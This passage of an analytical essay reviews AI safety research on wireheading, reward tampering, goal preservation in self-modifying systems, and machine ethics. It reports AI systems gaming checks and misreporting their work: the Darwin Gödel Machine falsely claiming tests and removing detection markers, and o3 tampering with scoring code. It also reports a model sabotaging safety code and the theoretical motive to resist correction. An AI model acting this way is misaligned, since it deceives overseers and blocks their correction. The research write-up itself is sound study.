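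Ring and Orseau also considered what happens if the outside world can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, where the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. Once it has set its reward to the maximum, it can lose reward only if something interferes with it, so it has the same motive to protect itself as Omohundro's chess robot. It may also be good at protecting itself, because it falsifies only the reward and can leave the rest of its observations alone. Unlike a drug addict, it keeps its ability to reason and perceive its surroundings.

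Stricter rules about self-modification do not help. The Gödel machine, a design by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Ring and Orseau remarked in a footnote that such a machine would still use the delusion box. If utility depends on observations, faking the observations increases utility, so the proof would succeed.

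### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Hibbard's proposal in "Model-based Utility Functions" was to define utility in terms of the world that the agent believes in. The agent first works out the most probable model of its environment, given its history *h*:

λ(*h*) = the program *q* with the highest P(*h* | *q*) × 2^−|*q*|,

where |*q*| is the length of the program in bits. The model has hidden states, such as whether a floor is clean, that the agent cannot observe directly. The agent then calculates the utility of a possible future history *h*′ by averaging over what those hidden states might be:

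*u*(*h*′) = Σ P(*z* | *h*′, λ(*h*)) × *U*(*h*′, *z*).

Each *z* is a possible sequence of hidden states, and *U* is the value that the designers give to it.

The cleaning robot behaves differently with this utility function. Suppose that the floor is clean 60% of the time when the robot works, and that its camera is right 95% of the time. When the camera shows a clean floor, the probability that the floor is clean is 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.02), or about 97%, so the robot counts 0.97 for that minute. Averaged over all minutes, cleaning without tampering is worth 0.6. Now suppose that the robot programs the box to show a clean floor and stops cleaning, so that the floor is clean only 10% of the time. The robot knows that the box would show the same picture whatever the state of the floor, so it ignores the picture and counts 0.1. Since this is less than 0.6, the robot will leave the box alone.

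Hibbard's paper contains two examples of agents that could deceive themselves and choose not to. He explained the idea with his own motives in a short note of April 2013, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He wrote that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he predicts, from his picture of the world, that as an addict he would stop caring about his health and his wife. He cares about them now, so he judges that outcome to be bad.

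The same reasoning supports his claim that an agent free to change its utility function will choose not to. If it switched, its later actions would be the best ones for the new function. Judged by the current function, those actions cannot be better than the ones it would take if it didn't switch. The agent uses its current function to make the decision, so it has nothing to gain by switching. For example, the cleaning robot could adopt the goal of having a dirty floor and then succeed almost all the time without effort. But it judges the switch by how long the floor would be clean, which is 10 minutes if it switches and 60 if it doesn't.

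The inequality is correct, but it protects a real machine only if the agent correctly predicts the effects of the change and nobody rewards or punishes it for having a particular goal. A robot whose owner will scrap it unless it accepts a new goal may reasonably accept if the new goal still leads to some clean floors. Also, because the inequality allows a tie, an agent may accept a change that seems to make no difference and find out later that it does.

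The method also assumes that designers can write the utility function *U* before the agent has learned its model. This assumption is harder to meet, because a learned model will not come with a variable labeled "clean floor". Hibbard therefore proposed that the designers write a description, which the agent would match to some structure in its model. He acknowledged that this builds in assumptions about the environment, so the method cannot work in every environment. He thought it should still work for machines that people design to act in the physical world. He also accepted that *U* would no longer have a simple mathematical form.

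A wrong match can bring back the problem of the delusion box. During training, the floor was clean whenever the camera showed a clean floor, apart from a few errors. The data therefore hardly distinguish the actual floor from the image that reaches the robot's processor, and the robot could match "clean floor" to either. If it picks the image, it will use the box even though its utility function is model-based. The match may also fail later, when the robot revises its model, say from solid objects to atoms, and has to find "floor" again in the new one. Yampolskiy's survey lists this as an "ontological crisis", a term from the researcher Peter de Blanc.

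### Yampolskiy's survey of defenses

Yampolskiy tried to cover every defense that anyone had proposed, and found a weakness in all of them.

| Defense | How it should work | Yampolskiy's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Hide or hardwire the reward function | The agent cannot edit it | A superintelligence will break in, or influence someone who has access |
| Reset it regularly | Any edit soon expires | The agent can make one temporary edit after another |
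| Revulsion | The agent avoids editing its goals | Much the same as for hiding it |
| Utility indifference, proposed by Armstrong | The agent gains nothing from an edit | It can act indirectly or through others |
| Outside control | Laws, surveillance or other AIs keep it in line | Laws are unlikely to work well, though a network of AIs might |
| Competition | Agents that wirehead lose to those that don't | A superintelligence may have no competitors |
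| Learned goals, proposed by Dewey | The agent infers from evidence which utility function it should have | It may learn a bad one |
| Goals tied to the real world, proposed by Hibbard and others | Utility depends on the state of the world | Nobody knows quite how to do it |
| Rationality | The agent foresees that wireheading would defeat its present goals | No agent can foresee consequences perfectly |

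The last defense had become the consensus, and Yampolskiy gave it the most space. Omohundro had pointed out that a chess machine gains nothing by increasing its counter of games won, because it can predict that doing so would not win it more games. Yudkowsky had imagined offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want to kill people now. Yampolskiy replied that a real agent that finds a pill does not know what it does and has to guess from an imperfect analysis.

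He gave the example of an agent that judges the effects of changes to its reward function with 99% accuracy. One decision in a hundred would be wrong and lead to an unsafe change. A superintelligent machine makes trillions of decisions per second, so it "will go astray as soon as it is turned on".

That calculation does not work, because very few of a machine's decisions are about changing its own goals, and a machine that understood the danger would make fewer still. Some wrong decisions, such as refusing a good change, would also be harmless. The risk depends on the chance of accepting a harmful change each time and on the number of changes. If the chance is 1% and the machine makes 100 changes, it has a 63% chance of at least one disaster. If the chance is one in a billion and it makes 1,000 changes, the total risk is about one in a million. Yampolskiy gave no reason to think that a machine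 far more intelligent than people would be nearer to the first case than the second.

He also suggested that an agent that fully understands its own design may realize that its real aim is to fulfill goals in general, and then choose easier ones. But the chess machine calculates expected wins, not how well it fulfills goals in general. Understanding this would not give it a different calculation to act on unless its designers had built one in.

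Yampolskiy's remarks about people tend to support Hibbard. He thought that people take drugs because they have no fixed goal, and that those with a cause they would not give up for anything are "essentially wirehead proof". This is roughly Hibbard's claim about agents that care about something outside themselves.

Yampolskiy and Hibbard agreed on more than Yampolskiy's abstract suggests. Both thought that an agent working for a reward signal will wirehead, and both accepted that a perfectly accurate agent with goals about the world would not want to. They disagreed about agents that make mistakes. Yampolskiy concluded that wireheading in rational, self-improving machines "above a certain capacity" was still unsolved, but he didn't say what that capacity was. Hibbard's note, written eleven days after JETAI received Yampolskiy's manuscript, in effect answers this, although it doesn't mention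 him. Hibbard wrote that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways, and gave the example that he may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair if he mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

Hibbard has the better argument about what such an agent would want. If it has the right goal and foresees the effects of a change, it has no motive to corrupt that goal. But his reply about mistakes is too quick, because mistakes about goals are unusually hard to undo. A cleaning robot that survives a fall down the stairs can learn from it because it still wants to clean floors, but if it accidentally changes what it wants, it loses its reason to change back. So Yampolskiy was right to call the problem unsolved, although his point about a trillion decisions does little to show it. The most important weakness in Hibbard's design is that nobody could say how to tie a goal to the real world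 in the first place, a problem Yampolskiy included in his table but gave only a sentence or two.

### Goals taken too literally

An agent that never touches its reward function can still do great harm by following its orders literally. Bostrom called this "perverse instantiation". Yampolskiy's example is an order to make all people happy. A superintelligence could kill everyone, since no unhappy people would remain. It could also surgically fix permanent smiles on people's faces, or give everyone a daily mixture of cocaine and Ecstasy. A machine without common sense would choose whichever method took the fewest resources.

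People have tried to solve this by careful drafting. Yampolskiy quotes a wish for immortality from the Open-Source Wish Project, a website, that specifies how fast the wisher's injuries should heal, how many days of illness are acceptable, and which international standard defines a year. Readers still found enough gaps to make a long list of corrections. If each clause has a 1% chance of containing a loophole, a wish with 200 clauses has an 87% chance of containing at least one.

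Yampolskiy nevertheless suggested developing a language free of ambiguity, perhaps starting from logical languages such as Lojban. His own division of wish granters into literal, malicious and benevolent ones shows that this would achieve little, because a precise language helps only with the literal kind. A malicious one would search for the worst result the wording allows, and a benevolent one would know what people want without precise wording.

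Language models have since made the common-sense part of the problem much smaller. They learned what people usually mean by "happy" from ordinary text, without anyone having to define it in Lojban. But the later evidence on whether systems act on what they understand is much less encouraging.

### Goertzel's GOLEM

Where Hibbard changed the agent's definition of utility, Ben Goertzel changed the process by which it improves itself. His JETAI paper describes GOLEM, short for goal-oriented learning meta-architecture, a fixed frame that can go around almost any AGI system. He wanted the system to be "steadfast", which meant that however intelligent it became, it would either keep its original goals or stop acting altogether. The parts, as he restated them in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021), are these:

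- The *operating program* controls what the system does at any given time.
- The *historical repository* stores its past actions and internal states, along with information about its surroundings.
- The *memory manager* decides what to store there and what to delete.
- The *predictor* estimates how likely a candidate operating program is to lead to a particular future world.
- The *goal evaluator* scores how well each possible world fulfills the goal.
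- The *searcher* looks for programs that do well on whatever measure it is using at the time.
- The *tester* checks how well a candidate predictor would have predicted the past.
- The *metaprogram* uses the searcher to find better versions of the other parts, and installs them.

To improve itself, GOLEM searches for a new operating program and estimates how well each candidate would serve the goal. Suppose the present program has an expected score of 0.70. The predictor gives a candidate an 80% chance of leading to a world that the goal evaluator scores at 0.9, and a 20% chance of leading to one it scores at 0.2. The candidate's expected score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, so the metaprogram installs it. A program that planned to stay in a delusion box would lead to worlds with low scores, so the metaprogram would reject it. The evaluator stays the same when the program changes, so a new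 program is never judged by its own standards.

Goertzel had described most of this design on his blog in *Chinese Parent Theorem* (Goertzel, 2010). The name came from a Chinese friend, who told him that a self-modifying AGI needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and keep nagging it about its original goals. In the design, the goal evaluator fills this role. Goertzel thought one could very likely prove that the system would keep its structure if doing so was part of its goal, the evaluator worked correctly, and nobody interfered with the hardware. He got partway through a proof and put it aside. The 2014 paper offers what its abstract calls an informal but careful argument.

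Tim Tyler, a reader of the blog, commented that the first thing to prove about such a system was that it would not wirehead. Goertzel answered that it could wirehead only by changing its structure or its evaluator, and that the theorem would rule out both. But a system can corrupt its judgment without changing either. The tester checks predictors against the historical repository. If the repository contains falsified observations, or if the memory manager has deleted observations that count against a predictor, a bad predictor can pass the test, and the evaluator will then correctly score predicted outcomes that will not happen.

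An honest record does not remove the difficulty, because the searcher tends to pick programs that the predictor overrates. Suppose the searcher examines 1,000 candidate programs, all with a true score of 0.70, and the predictor's estimates are typically off by 0.05 in either direction. The best-looking candidate will appear to score about 0.86, but the metaprogram will gain nothing by installing it. If some candidates are dangerous in ways that the predictor misses, a wider search is more likely to find one. Testing the predictor on the past gives little protection, since a much more intelligent program may put the system in situations unlike those in its past.

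Goertzel thought the goal evaluator was the hardest part. As the world changes, a sensible evaluator would have to update the details of the goal while preserving its spirit, which is very subjective. If another system supervises the updates, then something else, which Goertzel called the Chinese grandparent, has to supervise that system. He noted that the chain of supervisors has to end somewhere, perhaps with a human or fixed code. GOLEM therefore solves the problem of preserving a goal only for someone who already has a goal worth preserving and a reliable way to score it.

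His later work moved away from fixed goals. In 2021 he distinguished a fixed GOLEM, whose core parts never change, from an adaptive one in which everything can. He thought the fixed version would be easier to prove safe, but found it peculiar to constrain an advanced system forever by the requirements of a much less advanced one. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which describes the AGI system his group is building, includes a GOLEM that tests changes before adopting them and can return to an earlier version. Its goals may change too, though usually much more slowly than the rest of it. The document concedes that nobody understands well how goals would evolve in such a system. In it, Goertzel sees no rational reason to expect a drift into wireheading or megalomania and suspects that compassion is more likely, though he admits he is guided mostly by intuition. Ring and Orseau had given a reason to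 expect wireheading, at least in agents that work for a reward signal. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024), Goertzel looked for ways to hold certain features of a system constant while the rest of it develops.

Self-modifying programs now exist, and they work more like GOLEM than like the Gödel machine. According to *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), practical systems built on language models use tests instead of proofs, which are too hard to find. One of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrites the code of a programming agent and keeps versions that do well on a benchmark. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues reported that it had raised its score on one set of software problems from 20% to 50%. The agent sometimes claimed to have run tests that it had not run, and the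 researchers also set the system to fix this fault. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that their checking program used to detect false claims. Like Eurisko's rule forty years earlier, it had tampered with the measurement instead of fixing the fault. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents* sensibly concludes that a gain on a benchmark does not by itself establish that a system is safe.

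### From wireheading to reward hacking

Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna organized the theory in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), separating tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. They proposed preventing the first by having an agent evaluate its plans with the reward function it has when planning, and the second by basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. Both ideas are in Hibbard's paper.

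They also pointed out that if an agent judges everything by its present reward function and knows that people may change that function, it has a motive to stop them, even when its goal is bad and needs correcting. One way around this is to build an agent that plans as if its reward function will never change, so that it tries neither to change the function nor to defend it. Such an agent may waste some effort on projects that it will abandon once its designers give it a new goal. Since designers rarely get a goal right the first time, the motive to resist correction makes Hibbard's inequality look less reassuring.

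In 2022 Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne examined how an agent would learn what its reward depends on. They imagined a box that displays a number measuring how good the world is, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent could conclude that it is rewarded for a better world or for whatever number the camera reads, since its past experience fits both equally well. A curious agent can test this by holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera, and it will find that its reward follows the number on the paper. The argument requires an agent that plans far ahead and wants reward, but it shows that more data of the same kind would not solve the matching problem in Hibbard's design.

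Language models do not fit this theory neatly. Developers use reinforcement learning to train them, but the reward only adjusts the model during training, and the model need not represent reward or have it as a goal. Turner's argument that trained systems do not generally optimize their reward also applies to them. Researchers can, however, measure "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score by a method its designers did not intend. The term covers both exploiting a badly written test and interfering with the scoring.

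Models have rarely interfered directly with their own reward. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat on, starting with flattery and ending with altering a checklist to make its work look complete. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. It had never been trained to alter this code, but it did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 700, and in seven of those it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A model that hadn't been trained on the cheating tasks never altered the code in 100,000 trials. The researchers had shown that petty cheating can extend to the behavior Ring and Orseau described.

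Cheating on the task itself is much more common. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of software tasks and in about 30% of runs on a set of AI research problems, where it could see the code that scored it. The two sets differed in other ways too, but the gap suggests that Lenat's remedy, the first in Yampolskiy's table, still has some value. On one task, making a program run faster, o3 cheated in all 21 runs. In other runs it found the correct answer in the scoring program's memory and submitted it, or tampered with the timing.

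METR also asked o3 ten times whether what it had done was in line with the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. o3 had understood the order and cheated anyway, so a clearer language would not have helped. Yampolskiy had treated understanding an order and following it as one problem. He expected trouble from machines that misunderstand orders, and thought common sense would prevent it.

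In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tests also began to behave badly in unrelated situations. They had given it documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real tasks where those methods worked. When they asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting reduced the wider misbehavior by 75% to 90%, even though it went on cheating. Neither Hibbard nor Yampolskiy had considered anything like this. Both assumed that an agent's goal was a separate component, which the agent might keep or corrupt, whereas training a language model on one task can change how it behaves on all the others.

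The shortcuts that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues recorded in 2026 also look more like cheating on a task than wireheading, since many were ways to complete the task.

The distinction between changing a goal and falsifying the evidence that it has been met has lasted best of those drawn in the 2010s. It can be traced from Eurisko through the work of Everitt and colleagues to the Darwin Gödel Machine, and engineers can use it to decide what to protect, which is the scoring code in the first case and the records and sensors in the second. Hibbard's distinction between rewarding observations and rewarding states of the world is still sound, but developers cannot yet apply it to a language model because nobody can identify the part of the model that represents a finished job and attach the reward to it. Developers instead reward what a test or a human judge can detect. Yampolskiy's distinction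 between wireheading and literal-mindedness has become harder to draw in practice. For example, a model that rewrites a timer tampers with a measurement and also satisfies the scoring rule exactly as written.

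## Can a machine be made moral, and can it be wronged?

A design like GOLEM preserves whatever goal it starts with, so somebody has to supply a good one. Three papers in the JETAI issue examine moral rules, the values of other agents, and logic as possible sources of a good goal. A fourth, by Anders Sandberg, is about what people would owe to a machine that emulates a brain.

### The limits of machine ethics

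Machine ethics is the attempt to build moral rules or reasoning into machines. In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, Brundage (2014) accepted that it may make good behavior more likely in some situations. But he argued that it can't guarantee good behavior because of the nature of ethics, the limited computing power of any real machine, and the complexity of the world. He added that even a complete technical solution would not be enough to ensure good results for society.

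Making a machine moral is hard partly because people disagree about ethics and their principles conflict. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, discuss a care robot that has to learn when protecting a patient's health matters more than respecting the patient's wishes about medicine. Doctors could give it examples to learn from, but their examples would differ, and more data about the patient would not show whose were right.

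Even a simple-sounding choice can have too many options for a computer to compare. Suppose a program has to choose which 500 of 1,000 people will get a vaccine. If each dose helps only the person who gets it, the program can rank the people and pick the top 500. But if people can infect one another, the value of each dose depends on who else gets one, and there are more than 10^298 possible groups to compare. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, made the same calculation for choosing which half of his library to keep, and found that a processor checking a billion options a second would need over 10^289 seconds. The program can look for a good group, but it can't compare them all to confirm that it has found the best one.

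Because the world is complex, even a correct program can do harm in circumstances nobody thought of. In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) asked ChatGPT for a script that deletes every file in one folder that also appears in another. The script was correct, but a user who typed the same folder name twice would lose every file in that folder.

Brundage's claim about society applies even to a morally flawless machine. Self-driving trucks might never break a moral rule and still put thousands of drivers out of work. Whether those drivers share in the savings depends on taxes, ownership and labor law, which the trucks' programming can't determine.

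One reply is that people can't guarantee their own good behavior either, yet nobody concludes that moral education is pointless. Cave and colleagues also note that societies manage to act together despite deep disagreement, through courts, votes and public consultation. So a care robot would need only a rule that patients, doctors and lawmakers can accept, which is easier to find than the correct theory of ethics. Many machines don't need to reason about ethics at all. For example, a machine that estimates blood sugar from video and offers insulin at a set level has a hard factual problem to solve, but its designers have already settled the ethical question.

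These replies work well for machines whose mistakes people can notice and correct, but they are less reassuring about a superintelligence, where one mistake might be irreversible. Brundage's argument is therefore strongest against proposals to use machine ethics as the only safeguard, and it doesn't justify leaving machine ethics out.

### Values learned from others

In *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov proposed that an "infant" AGI learn its values from "mature" agents, such as people, instead of being given written moral rules. They reasoned that a new AGI lacks the concepts anyone would need to state good values to it, and that an agent that works for reward may find a bad way to get it, such as seizing the reward channel. They concluded that rewards should only start the learning, and that the agent should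 then value states of the world.

Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion, but he wanted an agent to learn a model of the world and of everyone's values before it began to act. Potapov and Rodionov objected that this first stage can never be complete, because new people with unknown values keep being born. They wanted an agent's values and abilities to grow together.

Their formal change begins with AIXI, which in simplified form picks the action with the highest value of

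Σ 2^−*l*(*q*) × *V*(*q*).

The sum runs over the programs *q* that fit the agent's history, *l*(*q*) is the length of each in bits, and *V*(*q*) is the future reward it predicts. Each *q* is a single program for the whole world. It need not contain a separate part that stands for, say, a person in pain, so designers have nothing to attach a value to. Potapov and Rodionov split *q* into a shared program *S*, which contains general regularities, and short descriptions *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, which *S* expands into stretches of the agent's observations. Each description works as a state, and the agent can learn *Q*(*s*, *a*), the value of taking action *a* in state *s*.

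They tested the idea on a much simpler learner. During a teaching period, it receives ordinary rewards plus "social" rewards from a teacher and learns *Q* from both. It then stores a copy of what it has learned, *Q*′, and from then on updates *Q* by the rule

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + (1 − γ)γₘ*Q*′(*s*, *a*) + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

*r* is the ordinary reward, *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and action, α is the speed of learning, γ is the discount on later rewards, and γₘ is the weight of the taught values. Without the *Q*′ term, this is SARSA, a standard method. The factor 1 − γ converts a long-run total into a value per step. For example, if γ is 0.9, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 10, and multiplying by 0.1 gives 1 again.

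Each test world had ten levels of five states. Every step earned a random reward between 0 and 1, but the teacher gave a reward of −100 for leaving one state on the last level. After the teaching period, Potapov and Rodionov changed the ordinary rewards at random. The table shows the percentage of bad states for three learners.

| Test world | Teacher stays | Teacher leaves | Teacher leaves, learner keeps *Q*′ |
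|---|---|---|---|
| Actions have fixed results | 2.1% | 30.2% | 2.1% |
| Actions have random results | 9.2% | 78.4% | 8.9% |
| Random results, regular layout | 3.1% | 60.0% | 2.1% |

The stored values worked about as well as a permanent teacher. The size of the advantage is less certain. Each round passes through one of five states on the last level, so in the first two worlds a learner that ignored the danger should reach the bad state only about a fifth of the time. The lesson was also easy, because the danger stayed in the same place and the penalty of 100 outweighs anything the agent can earn in a round of eleven steps. Like the penalty on Omohundro's chess robot, a taught value deters the agent only while the penalty is larger than what the agent could gain by ignoring it.

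People will not always be teaching deliberately, so Potapov and Rodionov also wanted the agent to work out what others value. It first has to detect that another agent exists. A model that includes a second agent takes more bits to describe, but after enough observations it explains them so much better that the total description is shorter. The first agent then repeats one action in a given state for a while and counts how often that state occurs. If the second agent likes the result, it will tend to return to that state. In their tests, the second agent did almost as well when the first inferred its values this way as when the first received them directly.

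Counting visits measures what people do, which may not be what they value. A gambler keeps returning to the slot machine, and a prisoner spends every night in a cell. An agent using this method would also pick up the faults of whoever it learns from. Potapov and Rodionov left open how to combine the values of different agents. They also wondered whether an agent with universal empathy might treat the universe as another agent and adopt its goals, and whether that would be safe.

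Their move from rewards to states has a deeper problem. A state in their sense is a compact description of the agent's observations, so an agent with a delusion box could fake the observations that go with a valuable state, just as it could fake a reward. Higher-level descriptions may make this harder, but the formula does not rule it out.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train language models, resembles the teaching experiment. People choose the better of two answers, developers train a "reward model" to predict those choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. Like *Q*′, the reward model stores what people taught and keeps guiding the learner when they are no longer watching. But it scores answers, whereas Potapov and Rodionov wanted to attach value to the state of the world. They also thought that an infant AGI would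 be safe because it would not know enough to form dangerous plans, and that it would acquire values as it learned. But a language model learns a great deal about the world from text before anyone trains it on human preferences.

### Gewirth's argument

András Kornai wanted a guarantee that did not depend on good teachers. He took it from the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, whose 1978 book *Reason and Morality* argues that agents contradict themselves if they deny one another's basic rights. A "prospective purposive agent", in Gewirth's terms, can act for a purpose and reason about it. Kornai thought any AGI would meet this description, so the argument would apply to it as much as to people. The main steps are these:

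1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. That purpose is good, in the sense that I value it.
3. I need freedom and well-being to act for any purpose at all.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere with them.
6. Every other agent has the same right.

The last step relies on consistency. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains, my only ground for claiming the right is that I am an agent with purposes, and every other agent has the same ground. Gewirth called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of those they affect as well as their own.

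Step 5 is the hardest to accept, because an agent can need something without thinking that others ought to leave it alone. Gewirth argues that an agent who denies step 5 accepts that others may take away its freedom, and so fails to treat its freedom as something it must have. But a chess player can need her queen to win, and defend it as well as she can, while agreeing that the rules allow her opponent to take it.

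Kornai quotes the philosopher Kai Nielsen, who thought that Gewirth's central claim "just has to be wrong" and that the task was to find out where. Even the argument's leading defender, Beyleveld (2012), acknowledges "widespread scepticism" in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights*. Kornai accepts that the matter is open and claims only that AGIs would have to behave morally if somebody could formally show that the argument holds.

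He also asked for less than machine ethicists usually do. The principle only had to stop an AGI from wiping people out. He did not expect it to settle every moral question or protect everything people value.

### Why Kornai wanted a proof

Kornai wanted the yearly risk from an AGI to be no greater than that of a mass extinction, which happens about once in 100 million years. He assumed that a processor could do at most 10^56 logic operations a year, which gave him a limit of one failure in 10^64 operations. Since physicists know even the best-measured constants to only about 12 digits, he concluded that no physical lock could meet this standard and that only mathematics could.

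Kornai's calculation contains a mistake. He took his maximum speed to be one operation per Planck time, about 5.4 × 10^−44 seconds, or roughly 6 × 10^50 operations a year, so the limit should be about one in 10^59. The mistake hardly affects his conclusion, but two other weaknesses do. First, the precision of a measurement is not the failure rate of a lock, and several independent locks can be far more reliable than any one of them. Second, like Yampolskiy's point about a trillion decisions, the limit does not account for how few of a machine's operations could kill anyone.

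Kornai knew that mathematicians make mistakes. He estimated at least one error per million papers, based on three well-known errors in at most three million papers in mathematics and physics. He therefore wanted a fairly short proof that a computer could check. His model was the first Sylow theorem, a basic result about finite groups. Two people wrote a 350-line computer-checked proof of it in two weeks. No AGI, however intelligent, can construct a finite group that violates this theorem, and Kornai hoped to bind AGIs to morality "the same way".

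But the comparison fails, because Sylow's theorem makes a certain kind of group impossible. Gewirth's principle, even if proved, would only make it inconsistent to deny people's rights, and an inconsistent agent can still kill them. Kornai recognized this difficulty and wrote that people live with contradictions all the time, as when they think "I know I shouldn't, but" over a slice of cheesecake.

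Kornai answered that more rational AGIs would restrain less rational ones. His argument needed a second theorem, that any system of logic able to prove more than a certain basic one also proves Gewirth's principle. AGIs that rejected the principle would then be worse at reasoning and would lose out to those that accepted it. He did not have such a theorem and called this part of his paper speculative. Even with one, his argument would work only if the AGIs that can prove the principle also act on it.

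### What the computer checked

The logicians David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller took up the formalization in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018), encoding the argument in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs line by line. In April 2019, they added a proof of a stronger version. The original says that each agent, from its own standpoint, has a right to its freedom and well-being, and the stronger version says that each agent must grant this right to every agent.

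They completed the proof only by adding premises that Gewirth had not stated. These premises are listed in the proof file, *Theory GewirthArgument*.

| Added premise | What it does in the proof | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Being an agent is essential to anything that is one | Lets each agent recognize the others | A real machine has to judge from what it observes |
| If something is possible, and good for an agent by definition, it ought to be so | Gets from "I need this" to "this ought to be" | It assumes much of what critics of step 5 reject |
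| What ought to be so ought also to be possible | Gets from a duty to its preconditions | Few |
| Somebody interferes with a thing exactly when it is not possible | Gets from "this ought to be possible" to "nobody ought to interfere" | It implies that somebody is interfering even when an incurable illness makes well-being impossible |

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller described the second premise as the weakest they had found that was sufficient for the argument. The premise also does not specify who has the obligation. Under the formula, something that is good for me ought simply to be the case, whereas a critic would say that at most I ought to pursue it. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), a later account of the method, leaves logics of agency to future work. These logics can represent who brings something about.

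The formalization showed that the conclusion follows once the extra premises are added, and an ordinary laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second. The premises are consistent, because another program found a small imaginary world, with one individual and two possible situations, in which they are all true. As Gewirth claimed, the step from "I" to "every agent" needs no extra moral principle, provided that "necessary" means valid in the philosopher David Kaplan's sense, where a sentence is valid if it is true whenever anyone says it. "I am here now" is valid in this sense, although the speaker could have been somewhere else.

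None of this shows that the premises are true. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), Fuenmayor and Benzmüller wrote that they did not aim to defend Gewirth, and that the merits of their work did not depend on Kornai's claim. Kornai and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had accomplished the formalization he had called for. That is correct, but Kornai's condition in 2014 was that the argument be conclusive, and a valid argument from disputed premises is not conclusive. Checking the argument by computer has mainly made it easier to see what a skeptic has to deny.

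Kornai worried that an AGI might give as little thought to people's purposes as people give to those of termites. The first added premise also hides this problem, because in the formal proof anything that regards itself as an agent automatically counts as one from every other agent's point of view. A real AGI would have to find out which things are agents, and Kornai thought designers might need to build in the ability to recognize people and make sure that the AGI valued that ability.

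### The conflict with the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals. Kornai wrote that Gewirth's argument, if free of error, would override the thesis for AGIs able to understand the argument. Müller put this more strongly in his 2016 editorial, writing that Kornai denies the thesis, but Kornai's denial depends on a proof he didn't have.

Stuart Armstrong thought the thesis needed a proper defense, partly because of Kornai. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, he first narrowed it to exclude goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be stupid, and goals too complicated for the agent to keep track of. He then argued that anyone who rejects the narrower thesis must believe there is some goal that no efficient machine could have, even if a whole society spent a million years and enormous resources trying to build such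 a machine. He thought this an extraordinarily strong claim, especially since people have pursued goals ranging from sainthood to serial murder.

He also pointed out that some designs have orthogonality built in. If a machine plans by maximizing a utility function, its designers can replace the function without changing how it plans. His argument is less direct for machines without a separate utility function, such as neural networks. He claimed only that high intelligence puts very little constraint on the goals a machine could have, and did not claim to have proved that people could build one with any goal they liked.

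Much of the disagreement is about what intelligence means. Armstrong takes it to be the ability to achieve goals in many situations. An agent with this ability could find no error in Gewirth's proof and carry on as before, because it could believe that it ought to respect people without wanting to. Kornai's argument requires a stronger kind of rationality, in which an agent acts on the moral conclusions it accepts. He could reply that Gewirth's proof starts from the agent's own purposes and so does not impose a rule from outside. But the proof's final step requires the agent to protect the purposes of others, which may not serve its own.

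Armstrong's definition is the relevant one because people who worry about AGI are worried about machines that are good at achieving goals. Gewirth's argument doesn't refute the narrowed thesis, even if every step is sound. A machine can also judge its own conduct correctly without acting on the judgment, as o3 seems to have done when it cheated on METR's tasks.

Kornai was still pursuing the idea in 2023, when he and his colleagues argued that an AI's alignment with human values may fade as it develops, whereas its rationality can only increase, so rationality is the better foundation for safety. They proposed testing designs in a closed environment where an AI can do nothing but run theorem provers. They would compare ways of connecting the part that deduces with the part that learns from experience, and test whether deduction should be able to overrule learned drives. They admitted that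 much of this was still only a research plan.

They also objected to alignment on moral grounds. They said it treats AI as a slave, and that people should respect the dignity of intelligent beings, even those that show no sign of feelings or consciousness.

### Could an emulated mouse suffer?

Sandberg was more concerned with suffering. His paper is about whole brain emulation. Researchers would probably start by copying the brains of small animals, so the first moral questions would be about laboratory mice and worms.

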